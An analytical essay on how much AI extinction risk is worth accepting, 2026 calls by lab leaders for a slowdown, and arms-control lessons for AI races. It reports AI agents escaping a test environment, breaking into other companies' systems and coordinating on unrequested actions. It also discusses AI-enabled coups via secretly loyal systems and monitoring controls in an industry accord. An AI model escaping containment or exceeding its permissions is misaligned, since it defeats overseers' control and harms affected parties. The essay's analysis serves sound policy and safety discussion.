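The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. (A journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024.) In the simplest version, using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but also brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should keep using it as long as

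yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this value at about 6 for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and whose willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. The risk therefore costs 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption a year, less than the 10% gained from growth. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12% and people should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration and thinks either could be right, so evidence that distinguished between them would be very valuable.

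As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With a 1% risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with γ, the curvature of their utility function. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling improves it by half as much as the one before.

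| Curvature (γ) | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Two people could agree on everything about AI and still accept very different risks because one of them cares more about becoming very rich. If γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to a person, is 2, even infinite wealth would make an average American's life only a sixth better than it is today, so they would have little to gain from taking the risk.

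Differences in wealth have a similar effect. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years. At a yearly risk of 1%, the richer person should stop immediately, but the poorer person should continue even at 2%.

Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they adopt the technology. This table gives the highest risk they should accept:

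| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Medical progress matters far more than wealth to cautious people, those with a γ of 2 or 3. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. A cautious person might therefore refuse a 5% risk for economic growth but accept a 25% risk for a cure for ageing.

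Caring more about future people can either lower or raise the risk from AI that someone would accept. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could adopt it safely 20 years later, most of those generations would live longer anyway, and the argument for taking such a large risk would disappear.

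### Bostrom's case for launching soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom became well known for warning that AI might cause human extinction, so his latest paper surprised many readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. The paper counts only the interests of people already alive.

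Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would give people a longer expected life as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

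People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, so that waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. The average person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Since a launch today would have an 80% chance of success, waiting also lowers their chance of living to see a successful launch by about two percentage points. Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of eight months, or 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%.

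A short wait is best if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting hardly reduces the danger. Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years before using the system widely. In one of his scenarios, where such a system already exists and has a 20% risk, the best pause is about 1.3 years.

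Bostrom also considers people who don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. Their best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing the tests and wait if it keeps failing. He notes that this only works if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom says they should generally prefer an earlier launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, then by his formula someone who expects to live 10 more years should launch immediately, and someone who expects to live 60 more should wait about four years. They disagree much less than in the invented example, because even the younger person gives up a lot by risking death before the launch. A government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would also launch sooner.

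### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and much of what living people want. A calculation based on people's own years of life leaves out how much they care whether humanity survives. Häggström suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live a thousand years.

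Bostrom answered similar complaints in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that he wouldn't endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a better one. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. A critic replied that caring less about future people is still very different from not minding if humanity dies out. The critic is right, and the difference greatly affects the result.

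Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measured that effect by rerunning Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of future generations. In one case, this moderate change in values lengthened the best wait before launch from eight months to 11 years, although every fact in the model stayed the same. These people would still expect to live for 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

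The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones makes the same assumption and notes that many people would reject it. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that, under the simple version of his model, killing almost 97% of humanity would be justified if the survivors could each live for 1,400 years. People who find that monstrous are objecting to the way the model adds up lives, and better estimates of the risk wouldn't change their minds.

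Other objections are about facts that evidence could in principle settle. Some readers thought medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer wait. Others doubted that whoever controlled the technology would share its benefits. If only a few people received the extra 1,400 years, most people alive today would have much less reason to gamble.

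Another question is who may take the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. A vote would stop a handful of developers from choosing the answer that suits them, though the old and the young would still want different things. In the invented example, waiting would probably win, since the median age of the world's population is a little over 30.

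A selfish developer may accept more risk than humanity should. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) therefore raises the worry that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. Suppose a developer will launch at any risk below 20%, while humanity should accept no more than 3%. A new technique then cuts the risk from 25% to 15%. The developer would have held back at 25%, but now it launches and exposes everyone to a 15% risk.

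### Better judgement with harmful aims

Nobody in these examples wants to hurt anyone, but better judgement is just as useful to someone who does. Blackwell's theorem applies whatever the decision-maker's goals are. A government can use a forecast of which districts will run out of food to send grain there, or to starve a region that opposes it.

The effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, has debated this problem under the name "improving institutional decision-making". Supporters hoped to help governments and other powerful institutions forecast better and make better use of evidence. In 2021, on the movement's online forum, Lizka Vaintrob distinguished between making an institution better at achieving its aims and making those aims better. Helping an institution achieve its aims is good for the world only if the aims are good enough.

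One defence of the work is that most institutions want roughly acceptable things, such as fewer epidemics and a stable economy, and that their mistakes hurt almost everyone. Better judgement should then do good on average, and advisers can refuse to help the worst governments. This argument is reasonable for thousands of health ministries and city councils, but less reassuring for advanced AI, where so few people make the important decisions that one with bad aims could outweigh the rest.

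The greatest danger is that someone uses AI to seize power. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups. Someone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many may refuse. AI systems could replace them. A head of state could deploy systems that obey no one else, or a company's leaders could sell an army systems secretly trained to stay loyal to those leaders. A small group might also have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

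A forecasting tool could help a group seize power even if the tool controlled no weapons. Suppose a general would gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 10 from a failed one, and puts the chance of success at 30%. The expected value of an attempt is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so the general stays loyal. With a perfect forecast, the general would know in advance whether an attempt would succeed, and would take power in the 30% of cases where it would. Drexler hopes that uncertainty will discourage states from racing to build AI, but uncertainty also discourages coups, and better forecasts would reduce that uncertainty.

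The result depends on who gets the forecaster first. If the government, the courts and other commanders have the same one as the general, they can find out when a coup would succeed and prevent it, perhaps by making sure no single officer controls all the drones around the capital. If they get it a year after the general does, they may be too late. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share powerful AI with several independent bodies and let outsiders check models for secret loyalties.

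Wide access may be hard to achieve. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users of forecasting and analysis tools at first, because the tools may take a lot of time and computing power to use well. The public would benefit mainly indirectly, for example by reading news articles based on the analysis. People with access to private information would also get more out of the tools. All this favours those who already have power, as does the White House's reported control over who can use the newest models.

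Sharing a tool widely also gives it to more people who would misuse it. That may be enough reason to restrict a tool that helps people design weapons. Tools for forecasting and political analysis are different, because someone planning to seize power usually relies on others not noticing, and those others have the most to gain from seeing what is happening.

### Can information improve what people want?

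Not everyone's aims are fixed, and some cruelty depends on false beliefs. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed babies barely felt pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies had fewer complications after surgery if they received a strong painkiller, and practice changed over the following years. The doctors already wanted their patients to do well, so they didn't need better values.

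Some dangerous plans for AI may depend on false beliefs in the same way. The head of a company might want sole control of superintelligence because they sincerely believe any rival would use it to enslave people. Good evidence that the rivals have similar aims and fears could make sharing control more attractive to them, but it wouldn't change the mind of someone who simply wants to rule.

Research on ethics professors gives some idea of how much difference moral knowledge makes. In 2014 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the views and behaviour of ethics professors with those of other academics. They found that 60% of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared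 with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the other professors, and these differences could have been due to chance. The ethicists were also no more likely to vote, answer students' emails or keep in touch with their mothers.

That comparison can't show what studying ethics does to a person, because people who become ethicists may have been different from the start. In a better test, published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then looked at campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating it, and stayed at 52% among the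 others.

The students therefore gave up about one meat purchase in seven, and a smaller follow-up study found a similar fall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the argument, the video or the discussion was responsible. Andrew Jalil and colleagues had similar success with a talk mostly about facts. They told college students how meat production affects the climate and health, and the students' meat consumption fell by 5.6 percentage points and stayed lower for three years.

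These results are encouraging because they show that an hour of teaching can have a lasting effect on behaviour. But most of the students' purchases didn't change, and choosing a different lunch is a small sacrifice. A developer who became convinced that future generations matter might have to give up a lead worth billions of dollars. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone's values would converge after enough reflection, and the people in charge of AI will make their decisions long before that is settled.

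## What have the best-informed people in AI done?

The heads of the leading AI laboratories have better information about the technology than almost anyone else. They see models that the public can't use, and they hear first when a test goes wrong. If better information were enough to produce good decisions about AI, they should already be making them. In September 2026 several of them said that AI was advancing too fast, so we can compare what they knew and said with what their companies did.

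The comparison is imperfect because the heads of AI labs know much more about what their models can do than about how dangerous the next ones will be. But other people making decisions about AI usually know less about both.

### Laboratories founded out of worry

People who worried about AI founded several of the companies that now compete to build it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

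In 2021 Dario Amodei and some of his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Huamani (2026) notes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two companies. In 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

A founder can have a good reason to do this. Suppose two laboratories are racing, and whichever wins has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful founder, whose AI would have only a 10% chance, starts a third laboratory that is as likely to win as each of the others. The overall risk falls from 30% to about 23%. But a third competitor may also make everyone hurry. If hurrying raises each laboratory's risk by half, to 45% for the first two and 15% for the third, the overall risk rises to 35%.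 With these numbers, joining the race reduces the overall risk only if hurrying raises each laboratory's risk by less than about 29%.

Nobody can rerun the last decade without OpenAI or Anthropic to find out which case applies. Anthropic has defended itself by arguing that it could start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still defends that aim but says investing in safety is no longer enough unless progress slows.

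### The calls for a slowdown

Amodei had asked for less a few months earlier. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed requiring powerful models to be tested by outside experts and letting the government block unsafe ones, much as it does with aircraft. He thought tougher measures might become necessary soon but didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them. That month, Anthropic also called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

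On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. It urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that pacing was probably in everyone's interest.

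In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

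Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. It has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

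Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what others did. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments. Amodei said that pacing didn't mean halting progress, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the behavior of dangerous ones.

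Within a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed with Dario Amodei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman promised to let in evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was right.

They weren't asking for a very slow pace. Altman expected progress to remain rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival states from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, testing models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full pause.

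Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, disagreed. Zuckerberg said that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe speed, partly because it would be liable for harm. Huang said market forces made new laws unnecessary.

### Washington, Beijing and the accord

The US administration mostly treated a slowdown as a danger in itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

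On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed for the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what the text asks of companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

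- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

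None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. That probably explains why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign the accord alongside people whose call for a slowdown they had rejected two weeks earlier. The accord could still improve decisions, because an auditor's report makes it harder for a board to stay ignorant. But if the board reads the report and goes ahead anyway, the only penalty is damage to its reputation. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

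Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. He was more open to it after meeting Xi again in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reported that he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but that he gave no details.

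Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under these laws, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. When the essay came out, AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

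### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic took some costly or inconvenient steps in the second half of 2026, but they also kept expanding:

| | Signs of restraint | Signs of speed |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Paused some training after the July incident; put off its stock-market listing; promised to let in evaluators | Released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra by December; sought at least $30 billion from investors |
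| **Anthropic** | Promised to let in evaluators | Agreed computing deals worth more than $180 billion; released Claude Fable 5.2 by December; pressed ahead with its own listing |

The figure for Anthropic's deals is the total of three agreements listed in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). It excludes the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic also pays SpaceX. Such spending is weaker evidence of racing than the model releases are, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or study safety, and one of the deals runs for ten years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after it disclosed the July incident, and three days before its chief scientist warned against continuing at full speed.

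On the day of the accord, OpenAI also presented products designed to make AI more independent. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It expected them to invest despite the warning.

By December, none of the restraint so far had measurably slowed AI progress. METR, whose staff had helped investigate the July incident, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that waited 90 days would fall behind by less than one doubling. The report doesn't show that the September calls had no effect, because companies had probably begun work on many of the autumn's models before then.

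### Was each company waiting for the others?

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If he is right, each company should act alone when it gives up little, and make larger sacrifices only if its rivals do too. Amodei's plan mostly fits this pattern. Letting in evaluators means sharing secrets with outsiders, but it doesn't set the company back months. A limit on speed could set it back that far, and Anthropic hasn't adopted one alone.

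OpenAI fits less well, because it paused some of its training without any promise from Anthropic, and Altman said it would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". These are real sacrifices, though perhaps smaller than they sound. Any company might stop to repair its systems after such a breach, and OpenAI was seeking private investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion while it delayed the listing.

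Companies also have a legal reason to wait, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust rules, which are meant to stop companies from colluding against customers. Amodei therefore wanted the government to allow some coordination. But Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an exemption before it worked on safety, so antitrust law isn't an excuse for everything the companies left undone.

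In September, four of the main competitors said publicly, almost at once, that they wanted to go slower. Meta had rejected the idea, and no Chinese laboratory had joined in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a range of danger in which two firms will race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. The September statements gave nobody much reason to change their expectations, because a company that planned to race while its rivals slowed down would have said the same things. The evaluators could eventually make such promises more believable, if the companies trust them.

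### Did the incidents change minds?

Amodei's June and September essays are some of the best evidence that information mattered. He ran the same company against mostly the same competitors, but in three months he went from asking for tests to asking for a slower pace. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that agents in the July incident had worked together to do things nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

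People inside the laboratories had warned of such failures. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety concerns raised within the company, months before its agents broke into other companies' systems. The executives apparently had much of the information they needed but didn't act on it until something went wrong. Similarly, theoretical arguments hardly moved the sceptical forecasters in the earlier study, but most said they would take a real demonstration seriously.

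This is a problem for the hope that better forecasts will improve decisions, because a forecast of the July incident might have had no more effect than the internal warnings did. But a tool with a long public record of being right might have been harder to dismiss than an anxious colleague.

The same evidence didn't persuade everyone. Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own in August, and a month later Zuckerberg still thought each company could ensure its safety alone. He may have thought the incident was easy to fix. Huang had more to lose from a slowdown than most, because he sells chips to the companies that are racing. Musk had worried about AI for years, so the summer's events can hardly explain his support.

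### Is the race itself a mistake?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether racing benefits the companies and countries that do it. She argues that people can race hard even when racing doesn't benefit them. She imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city that sees its rivals pulling can easily conclude that it must pull too, but it can't learn from their effort what the horses contain.

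Whether a city is wrong to bring its horse in depends on how likely the horse is to hold soldiers. Suppose a horse full of treasure is worth 10 to a city and a horse full of soldiers is worth −100. A city that leaves its horse outside loses 20 if its rival gets treasure. If the rival is certain to bring its horse in and there is a 10% chance of soldiers, bringing the horse in is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and leaving it outside is worth 0.9 × −20 = −18, so the city should bring it in. At a 30% chance, the same choices are worth −23 and −14, so the city should leave its horse outside even though its rival won't. The chance of soldiers at which the two choices are equally good is about 23%.

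In that range, a leader who races purely out of self-interest is making an error that better analysis could correct. Bessent's claim that nothing else matters if China gets ahead might be this kind of error. It assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, and Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet know how to do that.

But the result changes if soldiers from either horse would destroy both cities. If the two horses also contain the same thing, and there is a 30% chance that it's soldiers, a city whose rival goes ahead gets −44 by leaving its own horse outside and −23 by bringing it in. Holding back no longer protects the city, so racing isn't a mistake when the rival is racing. Both cities would still be much better off if both horses stayed outside, so Grace's other point holds, which is that people use the supposed need to win as an excuse for not trying to persuade their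 rivals to stop.

The leaders' statements suggest that they already understand much of this. Altman said that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and the employees' letter described the race as a trap. But Grace leaves out that racing is lucrative before any disaster happens. Anthropic expected to be worth trillions of dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. A founder who earns a fortune now and perhaps faces a catastrophe later hasn't necessarily misjudged their own interests. Her argument applies better to governments, which gain less from a company's share price and would have to live with a disaster.

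### Who would profit from a slowdown?

Critics in the United States and China suspected that the calls to slow down were good for business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the American critic Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, complained that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone else.

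Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Amodei's September essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge stock-market listing. Zhang Xiaorong, an analyst it interviewed, said the front-runners wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. Another, Liu Dian, argued that large companies can absorb the cost of audits and tests more easily than newcomers. Sacks had made a similar accusation in September, telling the companies to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic.

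The argument about audits is sound, since a fixed cost hurts a small company more. The timing is weaker evidence, because a company that wants a high price for its shares takes a risk by announcing that its main product is improving too quickly, and investors did react badly. Zhang suggested that a slowdown could help Anthropic explain away weaker growth. That is possible, but the same reasoning could explain almost any statement the company made.

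Looking at who supported the calls doesn't help much either. A company can want a slowdown to keep its lead or to catch up. Opponents had interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips in a race and China objects to the American chip export controls that Amodei wanted to keep. All these people may believe what they say, because people with a stake in a dispute tend to read the evidence in their own favour.

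A commercial motive wouldn't make the danger less real either. The stronger criticism is that companies can ask for strict rules in general while opposing particular ones. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states such as Massachusetts. Such lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay by its chief executive, because it concerns a law that might bind the company. If the new Congress takes up an AI bill in 2027, it will be easier to see which companies want to be slowed down themselves.

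## When has better information led rivals to restraint, and what else did it take?

The company heads who called for a slowdown in September 2026 mostly wanted the same thing, but none could rely on the others to slow down. Rival states have often been in this position. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fail to make deals that would leave both better off.

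A war, like a lawsuit, costs both sides something they would have saved by settling. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each state 10. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so both should prefer any split that gives each side more than 40. Fearon considers three reasons why rational leaders might still fight.

A side may have private information that it has reason to hide or misrepresent. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Russia might have offered more over Korea and Manchuria if it had known how strong Japan was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed to be strong, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining it.

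Another is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins the territory 70% of the time. A surprise attack is now worth 70 − 10 = 60 to either state, so each would need at least 60 of the 100 to keep the peace. No split gives both that much, even though each knows everything about the other. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely this large, but smaller ones still leave fewer deals that both sides would keep.

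A shift in power can cause the same problem. A state that expects to fall behind may attack early, because its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that AI could provoke a pre-emptive war, mainly through commitment problems. Better forecasts could add to this danger, because a state that sees the shift coming sooner has more time to attack.

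Finally, the stakes may be impossible to divide, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation, because rivals can usually compensate the loser or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because the princes could toss a coin for the throne but the loser might fight anyway.

Information alone can solve only the problem of each rival knowing things the other doesn't, and only if each can learn those things without relying on the other's word.

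### How checking can replace trust

Verification lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement. This turns part of a commitment problem into an information problem, because two states don't have to trust each other's promises if each would notice the other cheating in time to respond.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out how likely detection must be. In their model, a state that agrees not to arm receives a reward for complying. If it secretly tries to arm, it loses the reward if it succeeds, because its rival then finds out, and also if it fails and the rival catches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state will keep the deal if

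(s + (1 − s) × d) × R ≥ s × G − k

where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, d is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, R is the reward, G is the gain from being armed and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose an attempt costs 1, has a 20% chance of success and would bring a gain of 30. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. If the reward for keeping the deal is 10, the state will keep it if the chance of detection is at least 37.5%. But if success would bring a gain of 60, cheating is worth 11, and even certain detection won't deter the state. Verification can't replace trust when the gain from cheating is large enough, and many people fear that superintelligence would offer a gain that large.

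Inspections can also reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other countries unsure whether Iraq still had weapons programmes and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count.

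Coe and Vaynman think this conflict between transparency and security explains most failures of arms control. But in *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) say the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home and abroad, although the available technology has also limited it.

### The race against a German bomb

The American atomic bomb project shows how long a false belief about a rival can last. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who had no intelligence about the German project, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 if they knew as much as the Americans did. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, writes that such fears were arguably reasonable up to that point, because the two countries had been in similar positions.

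At about that time, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and stopped giving the work priority. The United States, by contrast, spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its project as in the first three, according to Ord's calculation in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). It therefore spent almost all the money after Germany had left the race.

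The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but refused to treat this as final. Failing to find a bomb project doesn't prove that there isn't one, and Groves thought even a small chance of a German bomb was unacceptable. That doubt also justified continuing his own project. In November a mission that had searched captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

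By then many scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target. Only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left. Rotblat later said he left because his whole purpose in being there had disappeared, although a biographer has suggested other reasons.

Good intelligence about Germany might have changed more in 1942 than in 1944. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped persuade the US government to pay for the Manhattan Project, and earlier evidence that the fear was mistaken could have delayed it. By 1944 the government had a nearly finished weapon and another enemy, Japan, to use it against, so it had reason to continue even if Germany had no bomb.

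### A danger that everyone acknowledged

Some of the scientists who built the bomb tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. In June 1945 a group led by James Franck told the American government that its monopoly on the bomb would last only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make international control harder. After the war, atomic scientists lobbied Congress and explained the danger to the public.

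Governments said they agreed that atomic weapons should be eliminated. In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy to find a way to do this. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted for the resolution.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 plan by American experts, argued that inspections alone would fail because making reactor fuel involves many of the same steps as making a bomb. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, and other countries would see this and have time to respond.

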